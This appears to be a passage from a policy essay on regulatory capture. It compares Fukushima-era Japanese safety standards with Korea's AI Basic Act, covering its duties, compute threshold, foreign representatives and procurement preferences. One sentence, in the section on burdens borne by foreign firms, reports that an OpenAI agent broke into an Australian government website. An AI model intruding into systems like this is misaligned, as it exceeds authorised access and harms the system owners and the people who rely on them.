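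The request is unusually clear evidence that a company supplied official text, but it is less clear who wanted the result. Officials had already decided in 1990 that plants could ignore long blackouts, and they asked the utilities to justify that decision. The utilities may have persuaded them earlier, or officials and engineers may have shared a belief that Japan's grid was too reliable to fail for long. Either way, the working group lost its chance to find out whether the decision was sound, because a company that has to argue for a fixed conclusion won't look for reasons against it, and the officials had asked nobody else to look.

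### An engineering society writes the tsunami standard

A professional body developed the method for estimating how high a tsunami could reach at a nuclear plant. According to the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (2012), the power companies commissioned it in 1999 to work out a systematic method, when none existed anywhere in the world. The society set up a subcommittee of academics and utility engineers under Shuto Nobuo, a tsunami researcher at Tohoku University. The subcommittee deliberated for two years and published its method in February 2002.

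In this method, engineers choose past tsunamis that left reliable traces and build model earthquakes that reproduce them. They then run many simulations, varying the position, depth and angle of each model fault. The plant has to withstand the highest water level the simulations produce there.

NAIIC counted 30 people on the subcommittee, including its secretaries. Seventeen came from the industry: 13 from power companies, three from the research institute that the power companies fund, and one from a utility's engineering subsidiary. Japan Press Weekly's *Power industry formulated tsunami guidelines for N-plants* (2011) counted 12 power company employees, three of them from TEPCO, among 41 members. The two counts probably describe different years, and the lower one may leave out the industry's research institute. By NAIIC's count, the industry had a larger share than the companies on Japan's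 current AI panel, which hold 11 of 32 seats.

The choice of which earthquakes to count mattered more than the simulations. In 1997, after a tsunami devastated the island of Okushiri, seven government agencies had advised coastal planners to consider the largest plausible earthquake as well as the largest on record. The civil engineers' society says it built its method on this new idea. But a subcommittee of the Science Council of Japan, which compared the main accident inquiries in 2017, found that the method covered only tsunamis with reliable trace records. No such record existed for the stretch of sea floor directly off Fukushima, so the method treated it as seismically quiet.

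TEPCO applied the method in 2002 and calculated a maximum tsunami height of 5.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi. NISA accepted the result, and the society's method became the regulator's working standard.

In July 2002, five months after the method came out, the government's earthquake research headquarters warned that a large tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. TEPCO's engineers applied that assumption in 2008 and calculated a tsunami height of 15.7 metres. Their managers asked the society to study whether the assumption was right, and did not build a higher wall. TEPCO's timeline of August 2011 shows that the company also referred to the society the question of the Jogan tsunami, which flooded the coast north of Fukushima in 869. In June 2009 Okamura Yukinobu, a tsunami expert at a government institute, asked a NISA panel why it had not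 considered Jogan at all.

The society's study was still going on when TEPCO showed NISA the higher estimates at a meeting of about 40 minutes on 7 March 2011.

Four days later an earthquake cut the plant's outside power lines. The emergency generators ran until a tsunami about 14 metres high came over the site, which stood 10 metres above the sea, and flooded generators and switchboards. Only Unit 6 kept a working emergency generator. The other five reactor units lost all alternating current, and some lost their batteries as well. Workers connected car batteries to instruments to read them. Designers had expected such a power failure to last half an hour, but outside power did not reach the first of the damaged units until 20 March, nine days after the earthquake, and by then three reactor cores had melted.

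### Objections to calling it capture

The engineers who wrote the tsunami method rejected the accusation from the start. In May 2011 the society's president, Sakata Kenji, complained that critics were counting committee members and ignoring the method's content. He wrote that the utility staff were safety specialists who took part because they knew what plant designers needed. He argued that an objective, systematic calculation could not be influenced by anyone's interests. The society added in 2012 that the International Atomic Energy Agency and the US nuclear regulator cite the method.

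Sakata is right that a list of employers proves little, and foreign regulators had no reason to flatter TEPCO. But his argument applies better to the calculation than to its inputs. Engineers can simulate a wave objectively once they have an earthquake to work from. Deciding whether to include an earthquake that nobody has recorded is a judgment about how much caution is worth paying for, and the utilities would have to pay. The subcommittee also considered multiplying the result by a safety factor, but set the factor at 1.0, which adds nothing. The society defends this by saying that the many simulations already build in a margin, giving heights about double those of past tsunamis.

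A government disaster council provides better evidence that the utilities' interests did not determine the 2002 method. The utilities had no majority on the council, yet when it chose the earthquakes that northeastern Japan should prepare for in 2006, it also left out a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima because there was no record of one. Many Japanese earthquake specialists seem to have trusted records over theory, and a subcommittee with no utility employees might have written much the same method in 2002. It is harder to believe that the utilities' interests played no part after 2008, when TEPCO had the 15.7-metre figure and sent the question back to a committee that included its own staff.

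Japan's Supreme Court raised a different objection in 2022, when it held that the state did not have to compensate evacuees. The majority reasoned that a sea wall designed for the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the actual tsunami, which was larger and came from a different direction. One of the four judges dissented. If the majority is right, a stricter tsunami standard might have changed little. That reasoning does not apply to the blackout guideline, because spare generators on higher ground and a rehearsed plan would have been useful however high the wave was.

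The blackout guideline is a stronger case for capture than the tsunami method. NAIIC concluded that the utilities resisted new rules because they feared shutdowns and lawsuits, which meets Carpenter and Moss's requirement of intent. For the tsunami method, the documents show that the industry paid for the work and held most of the seats, but not that its members pushed the result down.

The society has kept the arrangement. Its December 2012 member list includes staff from TEPCO and several other utilities, as well as an executive of the regulator's technical support body. The July 2025 list still includes a TEPCO employee.

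An interviewee in the ten-year review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2021) described Japanese nuclear regulation as "homework style". The regulator sets tasks, the operator completes them, and a plant that passes is considered safe. The regulator could instead set an objective, such as preventing harm to residents in an accident, and let the operator work out how to meet it. A regulator can easily turn a company's safety framework into homework, because the framework already consists of tasks the company knows it can pass. After the accident, TEPCO's president repeatedly said that the company had followed established standards, and this was true of the tsunami method.

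### What studies of AI policy have measured

Wei and colleagues did one of the first studies of how AI companies influence policy. In January and February 2024, Kevin Wei held 17 interviews with experts, including a congressional staffer, academics and people at think tanks. Thirteen interviews were with people working on American policy or research, three with people at EU think tanks, and one with a British expert. He showed each expert a table of mechanisms of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

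| Mechanism | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Managing information, usually by withholding it | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 |
| Overloading officials with information | 1 |

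Experts worried that company templates such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would set the agenda by determining what legislators thought regulation should look like. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which would spare them new costs while forcing their competitors to catch up. These comments came more than a year before California passed SB 53, which made existing practice compulsory.

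Most of the interviewees nevertheless did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that rules would be too weak or never be adopted. Only three discussed companies using regulation to keep out competitors, the danger Stigler emphasised.

The numbers measure what well-placed people had noticed, not what worked. A public mechanism, such as publishing a framework, is easier to notice than a private threat. Wei recruited nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models, and showing people a list of mechanisms probably prompted some answers. The interviews also took place before any of the main AI laws were in force. When Wei asked what regulation was for, interviewees named 14 different goals. Nearly everyone mentioned preventing harm, but beyond that they shared no idea of the public interest against which to judge a rule.

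In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture in five categories, from lobbying and revolving doors to "ethics washing" and disregarding existing laws. Pairs of researchers then read 100 news articles and marked the mechanisms they found. Twenty-five came from a discussion forum where researchers shared news, and the other 75 were Reuters stories sampled from the months around three international AI summits and the EU's negotiations over its AI Act. The team recorded 249 instances and found no capture mechanism in 11 of the articles.

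How often a mechanism appears depends heavily on who picked the articles. Lobbying turned up in 40% of the forum's articles and 3% of the Reuters stories, and the revolving door turned up in 24% of the forum's articles and 5% of the Reuters stories. The categories are also hard to apply. Working separately, the two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped any label they could not agree on.

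The team says it did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. It also uses the word much more loosely than Carpenter and Moss do, since it can count an article as containing capture mechanisms even when no rule changed. The list is most useful as a set of things to look for, such as industry consortia that set standards without other interested parties. Another is governments that repeat an industry's framing as their own, as MITI did during the Minamata affair.

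The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that AI safety rules are themselves likely to be captured. His argument is general and not based on measurement, but it is a useful corrective to the assumption that industry influence always produces too little regulation.

None of this research looks closely at Korea, Japan or Taiwan. One of the summits around which Birhane and colleagues sampled was in Seoul, but their search terms were for policy in the United States, the EU and Britain. The research also doesn't compare any rule that companies helped write with a similar rule written without them, so it is better evidence of what companies try to do than of what they achieve.

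### Officials who join companies

The Japanese call the movement of retired officials into industry *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". After the Fukushima accident, METI counted 68 of its former officials who had taken posts at power companies over the previous 50 years. One was Ishida Toru, who had headed the ministry's energy agency until 2010. He became an adviser to TEPCO in January 2011 and resigned that April, after the accident made the appointment look bad.

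A retired official who joins a company can call former colleagues, but the prospect of such a job may have a greater effect on officials still in office. An official in their forties who expects to need a second career has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that might offer one.

Two studies outside AI suggest that the movement of officials into regulated firms affects regulators' decisions. Horiuchi Akiyoshi and Shimizu Katsutoshi (2001) found that Japanese regional banks with retired finance ministry officials on their boards tended to hold less capital against losses. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Each examiner rules on many applications, so researchers can easily compare an examiner's decisions on one firm with the rest. AI regulators make far fewer decisions and seldom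 make two alike, so nobody could run the same test on them.

Since the end of 2008 Japanese ministries have not been allowed to arrange jobs for their retiring staff, but the education ministry was caught doing so in 2017.

### Company leaders who join the government

In Korea the most prominent job moves in AI have been from industry into government. In June 2025, within weeks of taking office, President Lee Jae-myung appointed Ha Jung-woo of Naver as his senior secretary for AI. Ha had led Naver's Future AI Center, the unit that discussed possible risks under the company's 2024 safety framework. Lee also chose Bae Kyung-hoon, the head of LG's AI research arm, as minister of science and ICT. Bae took office in July and became a deputy prime minister in October. Han Seong-sook, a former chief executive of Naver, became minister for small businesses and start-ups.

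None of them could have shaped the AI Basic Act from these posts, because the National Assembly had passed it in December 2024. They could have influenced the detailed rules, which the ministry released in draft in September 2025, two months after Bae's arrival, and finished the following January. But the ministry's institutes had been working on the rules since the start of 2025, and no published account traces a particular provision to Bae or Ha.

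There is a good case for such appointments. According to Park, only three of the twenty members of the parliamentary committee that handled the Act had a background in science or technology, while eleven were former journalists. The committee also oversees broadcasting, one of the most bitterly contested subjects in Korean politics, so parties choose members who can fight over it. Park blames the shortage of expertise for drafting errors, including two largely overlapping provisions on labelling AI-generated content. Someone who has run a laboratory would probably have noticed these errors, and would also know when a company was exaggerating the cost of a test.

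A firm that advises a regulator brings its own interests along with its expertise. An American interviewee told Wei and colleagues about a congressional hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange had sent former senior officials who had worked against cybercrime. They gave the committee helpful information mixed with points that suited their employer. A committee that needs such witnesses cannot reliably separate the two.

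A regulator can at least check whether an official's former employer gets special treatment. Korea's programme to develop national AI models offers a small test. In January 2026 the science ministry eliminated Naver's team at the first evaluation, although a former Naver executive was advising the president on AI. LG's team, whose former head was the science minister, advanced with the best scores. The two results could support opposite conclusions about favouritism. The scores alone can't settle the question, and two firms are too few to reveal a pattern.

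Favouritism towards one company may be a smaller risk than adopting the industry's view of safety. Someone who has spent a career building models could treat every developer fairly and still see safety as developers do, as a matter of test sets and release procedures. Kwak calls this cultural capture, which recusal rules do not prevent.

### Did Korea's ministry write the law for itself?

Park attributes the overall shape of Korea's law mainly to an ambitious ministry and strong pressure from civil society, with hardly any reference to company influence.

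The Ministry of Science and ICT was formed through mergers between a science ministry and a telecommunications regulator, and responsibility for AI went to the telecommunications side. That side began as a postal agency and gradually extended its authority to telephone carriers, internet providers and digital platforms, partly by stretching a legal category that originally covered the resale of telephone circuits. A single law covering AI in every industry gave the ministry a claim over a technology that other ministries also wanted to regulate. Park calls this bureaucratic rent-seeking, meaning that officials used regulation to increase their own authority.

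He adds, more sympathetically, that ministers wanted a law quickly because Korean media and voters tend to blame the government after an accident if there was no law to punish anyone.

Civil society groups, including an association of progressive lawyers and several digital rights organisations, pushed for rules like the EU's. The ministry had wanted the Act to declare that companies could release AI first and face regulation later. The groups objected, and in 2023 the National Human Rights Commission recommended removing the principle. The bill lapsed at the end of the parliamentary term. The next parliament dropped the principle and passed a law that combined support for industry with duties for companies.

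Parliament removed a principle that companies had every reason to want, so the law is unlikely to have been written to the industry's wishes. Park reports that Korea's platforms welcomed the Act's support measures but worried about its duties. He does give companies some influence. The government was reluctant to copy the EU in full because Naver and Kakao had survived against American competitors, and officials considered the American software lobby's comments carefully because of Korea's alliance with the United States and the risk of trade disputes.

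Park's evidence on what civil society did is solid because the statements and bills are public. His evidence on the ministry's motives is weaker. It consists of the ministry's history, the choice of a broad law over narrower ones, and what officials implied informally. This evidence would look much the same if the ministry had honestly believed in one law for all of AI. Park also took part in some of the events and had advised the ministry against the approach it chose.

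### Protecting the employer instead of the applicant

The ministry's later guidelines are a better test of whose interests prevailed. The Act puts duties on "AI business operators" and requires them to protect "users", whom it defines as those who receive AI products or services. Operators either develop and provide AI or use it to provide products or services. The ministry was worried about burdening every industry in the country, so it emphasized the word "provide" in the second category. Under this reading, a company that uses an AI tool internally is a user, because it receives the tool from someone else. Many readers had assumed that the second category included any business that uses AI in its work, such as an employer or a bank.

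Park illustrates the effect with a hiring tool.

| Party | Under the EU AI Act | Under the Korean guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Company that develops the tool | Has duties | Has duties |
| Start-up that resells it unchanged | Has lighter duties | Has duties |
| Employer that hires with it | Has duties | Protected, as the user |
| Job applicant | Protected | Not protected as a user |

A job applicant's main protection under the Act is the impact assessment, which covers effects on people's fundamental rights, but operators only have to "endeavor" to carry one out. Park thinks it is natural for a telecommunications regulator to make the mistake of treating the employer as the one who needs protection, because telephone customers, including businesses, need protection from a carrier that controls the only line. An employer buying software doesn't depend on the developer in that way, and often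 has more control than the developer over how the tool treats applicants.

Korea's rule does not look as though the country's leading AI developers captured it. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said developers typically aim to shift duties from those who build general-purpose models to those who deploy them. The Korean ministry did the opposite, moving duties towards developers and resellers. This benefited the employers, lenders and hospitals that use AI, a far larger group with plenty of political weight. Naver and the LG group's companies also benefit when they buy AI tools for their own use, but so does almost every large firm in Korea.

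Those firms may well have lobbied for the result, but Park documents no such campaign, and the ministry's wish to avoid a backlash is enough to explain it. Without evidence that an industry worked for the outcome, this is not capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, though the effect on the job applicant is the same.

The presidential AI council's call for amendments also follows a template, a proposal from a Korean Association for AI and Law subcommittee that Park chaired.

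## Who is kept out: foreign firms and small firms

Under the Korean ministry's interpretation of the AI Basic Act, a start-up that resells a hiring tool has duties, but an employer that buys the tool does not. A safety rule can therefore affect who competes as well as who is protected. A company that helps draft the rule knows its own costs and can guess its rivals', so it can support a requirement that it can meet easily but a competitor will struggle to meet.

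The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a firm might raise its competitors' costs rather than undercut their prices. A firm that cuts prices to drive out competitors loses money first and may never get it back. If it raises their costs instead, they cut output straight away, and the firm can charge more or take their customers without any of them going bankrupt. The firm can profit even if its own costs rise, provided that the market price rises by more than its average cost.

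### Cost, design and certification

A fixed cost is the simplest way to exclude a rival. Suppose a rule makes every developer spend 2 billion won a year on testers, an outside auditor and paperwork, however many customers it has. That is 0.02% of revenue for a firm with revenue of 10 trillion won, roughly Naver's size, and 20% for a firm with revenue of 10 billion. If sales volumes stay the same, the large firm can recover the money by raising prices 0.02%. The small firm would have to raise them 20%, which its customers are unlikely to accept. If it left prices unchanged and its profit margin had been 10%, it would go from earning 1 billion won a year to losing 1 billion.

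A fixed cost of this kind does not make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so firms that stay have no direct reason to raise prices. Instead, it makes small firms leave or never start, which leaves the large ones with less competition. The 2 billion won figure is invented, and a real rule would probably cost a large developer more than a small one. But unless the cost grew in proportion to revenue, the small firm would still pay a larger share of its revenue.

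Drafters can also write a test that suits the incumbent's system. If a Korean guideline made the test sets in Naver's 2024 framework compulsory, Naver would have an advantage because its researchers helped to build them. A foreign developer would first have to find Korean speakers who could interpret its model's failures. But a chatbot for Koreans should be tested in Korean, so the requirement could be both good safety practice and a handicap for foreign firms.

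Sometimes the advantage comes from an assumption that nobody on the committee thought to question. The Korean guideline on high-impact AI expects developers to give information, education and training to the businesses that supply their systems to others. Park points out that this is hard for a developer that publishes an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, because it may not know who those businesses are. Companies that sell access under contract don't have this problem.

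The last method is to control certification. Even when the test is fair, a certifier can refuse applications from abroad, take months over them, or demand technical details that a newcomer would not want its competitors to see. These barriers may not appear in the text of the rule.

### Metal baseball bats

Japan's dispute with the United States over metal baseball bats was mostly about certification. Bats that break or lose their grip can injure people, and MITI regulated them under the Consumer Product Safety Law of 1973, which required a safety mark. A Japanese manufacturer could get its factory and model approved, then put the mark on its bats itself. An American manufacturer could not apply for this approval from abroad, so inspectors had to check each shipment of its bats after it reached Japan.

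Bats from both countries had to be safe, and the Americans objected mainly to the procedure. Inspecting every shipment adds cost and delay, and an importer cannot be sure the goods will pass until they have crossed the Pacific.

In 1982 the United States took the complaint to the GATT, the world trade agreement of the time, under its code on product standards. In May 1983 Japan's parliament amended more than a dozen certification laws, covering far more than sports equipment, so that foreign manufacturers could apply directly for approval. This removed much of their disadvantage while Japan kept its safety requirements.

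Japanese bat makers benefited from the rule, though the government was its formal author and the dispute does not show that the firms wrote it. Officials who design a procedure around the factories they can visit may exclude foreign firms without meaning to, and domestic firms have no reason to point this out.

### WIPI and the late arrival of the iPhone

Korea's mobile software standard, WIPI, is closer to co-drafting. In the early 2000s each Korean carrier used its own software to run games and other programs on phones, so developers had to adapt the same game several times. The carriers, handset makers, ETRI and TTA worked on WIPI as a common platform in an industry forum. From April 2005 the Ministry of Information and Communication required new phones with internet access to include WIPI. ETRI and TTA now help write Korea's AI guidelines for that ministry's successor.

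WIPI was a compatibility rule, not a safety rule, but it shows how a jointly drafted standard can shut out a different design. The American chip company Qualcomm had a competing platform, BREW, which one Korean carrier already used. After pressure from Washington, Korea agreed in 2004 to allow other platforms alongside WIPI, but every phone would still need WIPI.

That compromise suited companies willing to make a special version for Korea. Samsung and LG already did so, and their home market was large enough to justify the work. For a foreign manufacturer that sold the same phone everywhere, Korea was a modest market with an unusual requirement. Apple launched the iPhone in the United States in June 2007 and did not add WIPI.

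The Korea Communications Commission, which had taken over telecommunications regulation, decided in December 2008 to drop the requirement from April 2009. The carrier KT began selling the iPhone on 28 November 2009, almost two and a half years after its American launch.

WIPI explains only part of the delay, since the first iPhone went on sale nearly eight months after the requirement ended. Apple also needed clearance under Korea's law on location data, and carriers that earned money from their own content stores had reasons to be wary of Apple's store. But no carrier could have sold an ordinary iPhone to the public while the requirement was in force.

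The standard did little for small Korean developers either, though it was supposed to help them. The carriers added their own extensions, so developers still had to adapt their programs for each carrier. Meanwhile, the standard protected Samsung and LG at home from a product that was changing the industry abroad, and both were late to the modern smartphone.

### Cloud computing for public agencies

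In 2016 Korea introduced a security certificate for companies that sell cloud computing to public bodies. The Korea Internet & Security Agency runs the scheme under the science ministry. For years the main requirements included keeping data in Korea, using encryption that the Korean authorities had validated, and serving the public sector from physically separate equipment.

The last requirement was the hardest for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Their business depends on sharing machines among many customers, with software keeping each customer's data separate. They would have had to build separate facilities for the Korean government. Naver, KT and NHN built such facilities and won certificates, while the large American providers remained uncertified.

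In January 2023 the ministry divided the certificate into three tiers and accepted separation by software in the lowest, which covers systems without personal data. Korean cloud companies had opposed the change. Microsoft received a certificate at that tier in December 2024, and Google and Amazon followed in early 2025. These certificates gave them access to the least sensitive systems, while the more valuable contracts stayed with providers that met the stricter requirements.

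The security argument here is serious. North Korean hackers regularly attack the South's public bodies, and a government has reason to worry that a foreign court could order a provider to hand over government data. Physical separation also limits the damage if the software fails. But the 2023 reform suggests that the earlier rule was too broad, because it required the same precaution for public information as for sensitive records.

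Officials wrote the Korean rule requiring separate facilities, as in the bat case. Korean providers' influence is easier to see in their resistance to loosening it. By then they had paid for separate facilities, and a looser rule would have made that investment less valuable. A firm can therefore come to depend on and defend a standard it had no part in writing.

### Who trains above 10²⁶ FLOPs?

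The strictest safety duty in Korea's AI Basic Act applies to AI models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOPs. CCIA, an American lobby whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, told the ministry that this threshold could discriminate against US companies and spare their Korean and Chinese competitors. It argued that this might breach Korea's commitments at the World Trade Organization and under its trade agreement with the United States.

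The size of the models supports the first half of this complaint. A common estimate of the computing used in training a language model is six times the number of parameters active for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. SK Telecom's A.X K1, one of the largest Korean models when the Act came into force, has about 33 billion active parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens. This gives about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, a fiftieth of the threshold. The table compares this figure with one calculated the same way for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and with estimates for two American models by the research group Epoch AI, which Park cites.

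| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOPs) | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above Korea's 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 (Korea) | 2 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| GPT-4.5 (US) | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4 (US) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

When the ministry presented the draft decree in September 2025, however, it said that no model anywhere yet met the standard, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. Both American models in the table were already on the market. Park calls the estimates speculative, and companies seldom publish how much computing they used, so officials may have lacked proof that either model met the standard. It is safer to say that in January 2026 the duty could apply only to foreign developers than to say that it already applied to particular ones.

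The threshold had not changed by November 2026, when ZDNet Korea's 김 reported that the decree's other two conditions, on technology and risk, also still applied. 김 did not name any system that met all three. Korean developers probably remain below the threshold. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that in August Ha Jung-woo, by then vice chairman of the presidential AI council, wanted a review of whether the national model project could still narrow the gap with frontier models.

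But the threshold does not seem designed to burden foreign firms. The ministry took the figure from American policy. If the ministry had wanted to catch as many foreign models as possible while sparing Korean ones, the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ would have worked better, since A.X K1 would still have fallen below it by a factor of five.

CCIA's own comments also weaken the claim of harm. The lobby group conceded that the duties were "not onerous" and matched what companies already did voluntarily. The government can order a company that breaks the Act to correct or suspend a service, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. A large American developer would not leave Korea over such costs.

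The better objection is that the rule misses some capable models. CCIA noted that DeepSeek-V3 would fall outside it despite having capabilities comparable to those of models it covers. Park notes that a model's abilities now depend on the computing it uses while answering as well as during training. As developers learn to build capable models with less computing, the threshold could leave out such systems from Korea and China while still covering American ones.

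### A representative in Seoul

Only foreign firms must appoint a local representative, which may be a law firm. The requirement applies to a company that has no address or office in Korea and meets any of four conditions. The thresholds for the first three are listed below, with dollar figures from the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters.

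| Measure | Threshold in won | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue in the previous year | 1 trillion | 662 million |
| Revenue from AI services in the previous year | 10 billion | 6.6 million |
| Average daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year | 1 million people | Not applicable |

The fourth condition catches a foreign company that the ministry has already fined for disobeying an order under the Act.

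Total revenue includes sales outside Korea, so a large company could need a representative even if it has few Korean customers. The rule is otherwise mild. Its thresholds follow those in Korea's existing laws on online services and personal data, which foreign companies already know. Small foreign developers are exempt unless they have many Korean users or a record of noncompliance. For a large company, hiring a law firm to receive official letters would cost a negligible share of revenue.

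The provision also answers a complaint from Korean technology companies, which have long argued that their own regulators put them at a disadvantage because an official can easily summon Naver but may struggle to reach a competitor in California. If a rule applied to all firms but was enforced only against domestic ones, it would favour foreign firms. A local representative makes the Act easier to enforce against foreign firms as well as domestic ones.

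### Priority in public purchasing

An amendment to Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2025, favours some suppliers without banning the rest. It requires public bodies to give AI products priority when they buy goods and services. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) confirms that the amendment took effect on 21 July 2026.

The preference favors products that use AI over those that do not. A product can qualify if the ministry lists it or an industry association confirms that it uses AI, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft decree. The summary does not mention any requirement that the supplier be Korean.

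The association is KOSA, which represents Korean software and AI companies and also runs the help desk that advises businesses on the Act. It therefore decides whether products that compete with its members' products qualify for priority. The decision should be fairly simple, because KOSA confirms only that a product contains AI, not that it is safe or good. But the procedure at issue in the dispute over bats looked just as routine. A foreign supplier that had to apply through a Korean partner, or wait longer than a member, would be at a disadvantage even if KOSA eventually approved every application.

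A second preference could matter more to small firms. Article 35 requires public bodies to give priority to high-impact products that have been through an impact assessment. Companies aren't fined for skipping the assessment, but those that want public contracts have a commercial reason to pay for one. This encourages suppliers to consider the job applicants and patients whom the rest of the Act largely overlooks, but it also favours suppliers that have the staff to carry out an assessment.

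Neither preference removes the restrictions on cloud services. Under the 2023 tiers, an agency could not move a system holding personal data to a provider with only the lowest certificate, no matter how advanced the provider's AI was.

Korea's industrial policy favours its own developers much more openly. According to *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (Kim, 2026), the government plans to give everyone in the country a free chatbot with no usage limits from December 2026, and it will run on Korean models. Foreign companies that charge for a similar service will have to compete with a free one. Because officials can help a national champion openly in this way, they have little need to hide the help in a safety guideline.

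### What the start-ups said

Small Korean firms have a stronger case than large American ones that the rules keep them out. The duties on high-impact and generative AI apply to firms of any size, and Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, notes that many smaller businesses have no legal or compliance team. Lee cites a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, a Korean support organisation, in which 98% of 101 local AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply.

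The figure is weak evidence about cost. The ministry published its final guidelines only on 22 January 2026, so in December even a diligent company could not have known exactly what it had to do. The respondents also had a reason to appear overburdened, because a bill to delay the Act was before parliament. The survey also cannot show that small firms were worse prepared than large ones without large firms' answers to the same questions.

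Several parts of the Act reduce the burden. A firm that resells a system unchanged can rely on some of the developer's work. Few services count as high-impact, fines are suspended for at least a year, and the ministry has promised start-ups advice and money. Most start-ups will mainly have to label what their AI produces, which will cost far less than the 2 billion won in the example above.

The relief for resellers does not cover a start-up that trains its own model, or substantially alters someone else's for hiring or lending. Reselling is therefore the cheapest way for a small company to comply, which benefits the large developers whose products it would resell.

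Established firms in Korea have used political pressure to block a newcomer. In 2018 the start-up TADA began offering rides in 11-seat vans with drivers, using an exception in the transport law. *From Fast Follower to Innovation Leader*, published by ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours lighter regulation, recounts how the taxi industry campaigned against the service. The Fair Trade Commission warned that a ban could harm competition, and in February 2020 a trial court found the service legal. Parliament nevertheless banned TADA's model the following month, just before a general election. Higher courts upheld the trial court's ruling in 2022 and 2023. The taxi industry could put pressure on legislators directly, so it did not need a seat on a drafting committee.

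Nothing comparable has happened under the AI Basic Act. Naver has an estimated 63% of Korea's search market and Google 30%, so Naver has a lead to protect. But no published evidence shows that it asked for rules to keep start-ups out.

### What foreign companies got by objecting

Foreign developers have had a hearing in Seoul. CCIA's comments on the draft decree can be compared with what the ministry finally adopted.

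| CCIA's request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Delay enforcement, preferably for a year | Granted, though the ministry had already announced such a delay |
| Put all three conditions for the safety duty in the decree, not just in guidelines | Granted |
| Drop the computing threshold | Refused |
| Apply the safety duty to models instead of systems | Refused |
| Define "user" as the person who finally receives the service | Refused; businesses that deploy AI also count |

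The ministry accepted requests to delay or clarify the law but refused requests to change whom it covered. Consultation did not give the Americans a veto, and others may also have supported the two requests the ministry granted.

Foreign firms have leverage beyond the quality of their arguments. According to Park, Seoul wants to avoid a trade dispute and keep access to their technology. The United States restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June, and in August Ha warned that American export controls on the most advanced models could return. A Korean start-up has no foreign government to speak for it and no technology that the ministry fears losing.

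### When a burden on foreigners is justified

A safety rule may apply mainly to foreign companies because they make the riskier product. OpenAI's agent broke into an Australian government website, and Australia has no developer of comparable size. Any duty Australia now places on frontier developers will apply almost entirely to foreign companies, but that is a poor reason not to impose one.

Trade law offers a way to distinguish a justified burden on foreign firms from a disguised preference for domestic ones. In 2009 the United States banned cigarettes with flavours that appeal to the young, including clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia. It exempted menthol cigarettes, most of which American companies made at home. In 2012 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges accepted that preventing young people from smoking was a legitimate aim, but they ruled against the United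 States because menthol also attracts young smokers, so exempting it did not fit that aim.

The same question applies to Korea's threshold, although that case concerned goods and most AI reaches customers as a service. Korea can defend a line that only American developers cross if models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ FLOPs are clearly less dangerous. But if DeepSeek's models or Korea's own can do similar harm with far less training compute, the exemption is like the one for menthol cigarettes.

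The ministry could answer the objection by keeping the computing threshold and also applying the safety duty to any model that shows a dangerous capability in tests. This would cover efficient models from any country without affecting most start-ups. It would also be the first version of the rule that might require a Korean national champion to submit its own results to the minister.

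## Whether the state can check the draft and refuse it

If a Korean AI developer had to submit its test results to the ministry, officials would have to check that the results were accurate and be willing to refuse a company they were relying on for the country's AI plans. Korea's industrial policy once had a method for doing both, at least for exports, but scholars still disagree about how well it worked.

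### Cheap loans in return for exports

Amsden called the method reciprocity. Governments tied every subsidy to a standard they could monitor, so "nothing was given away for free," as she writes in *Industrialization under New WTO Law* (1999). She compares the arrangement to a control mechanism in engineering, in which a sensor measures what is happening, an assessor compares it with what should be happening, an effector changes behaviour that falls short, and a communications network connects them. The Korean car industry shows how these parts worked in practice.

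The government's side of the bargain was cheap credit and a protected market. Amsden's *East Asia's Challenge* (The American Prospect, 1990) gives three inflation-adjusted interest rates for Korea. Borrowers on the informal "curb" market paid 15 to 20%, and important customers of the state-owned banks paid about a quarter of that. The most favoured firms borrowed abroad at rates below zero, so they repaid less in real terms than they had borrowed. Carmakers also borrowed at negative real rates in the 1970s, according to Cherif and colleagues, and import barriers kept foreign cars off Korean roads for 25 years.

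In return, the government wanted exports. Under Park, firms had to file export returns every month, according to the Lowy Institute's *Interview How Asia Works Part II*, and from 1982 carmakers also had to report export targets. The share of Korean-made cars that were exported fell from 20% in 1981 to 11% in 1983, then rose to 53% in 1988. The rise was partly due to Washington, which persuaded Japan in 1981 to limit its car exports to the United States. Japanese makers switched to more expensive models, leaving room for small Hyundais.

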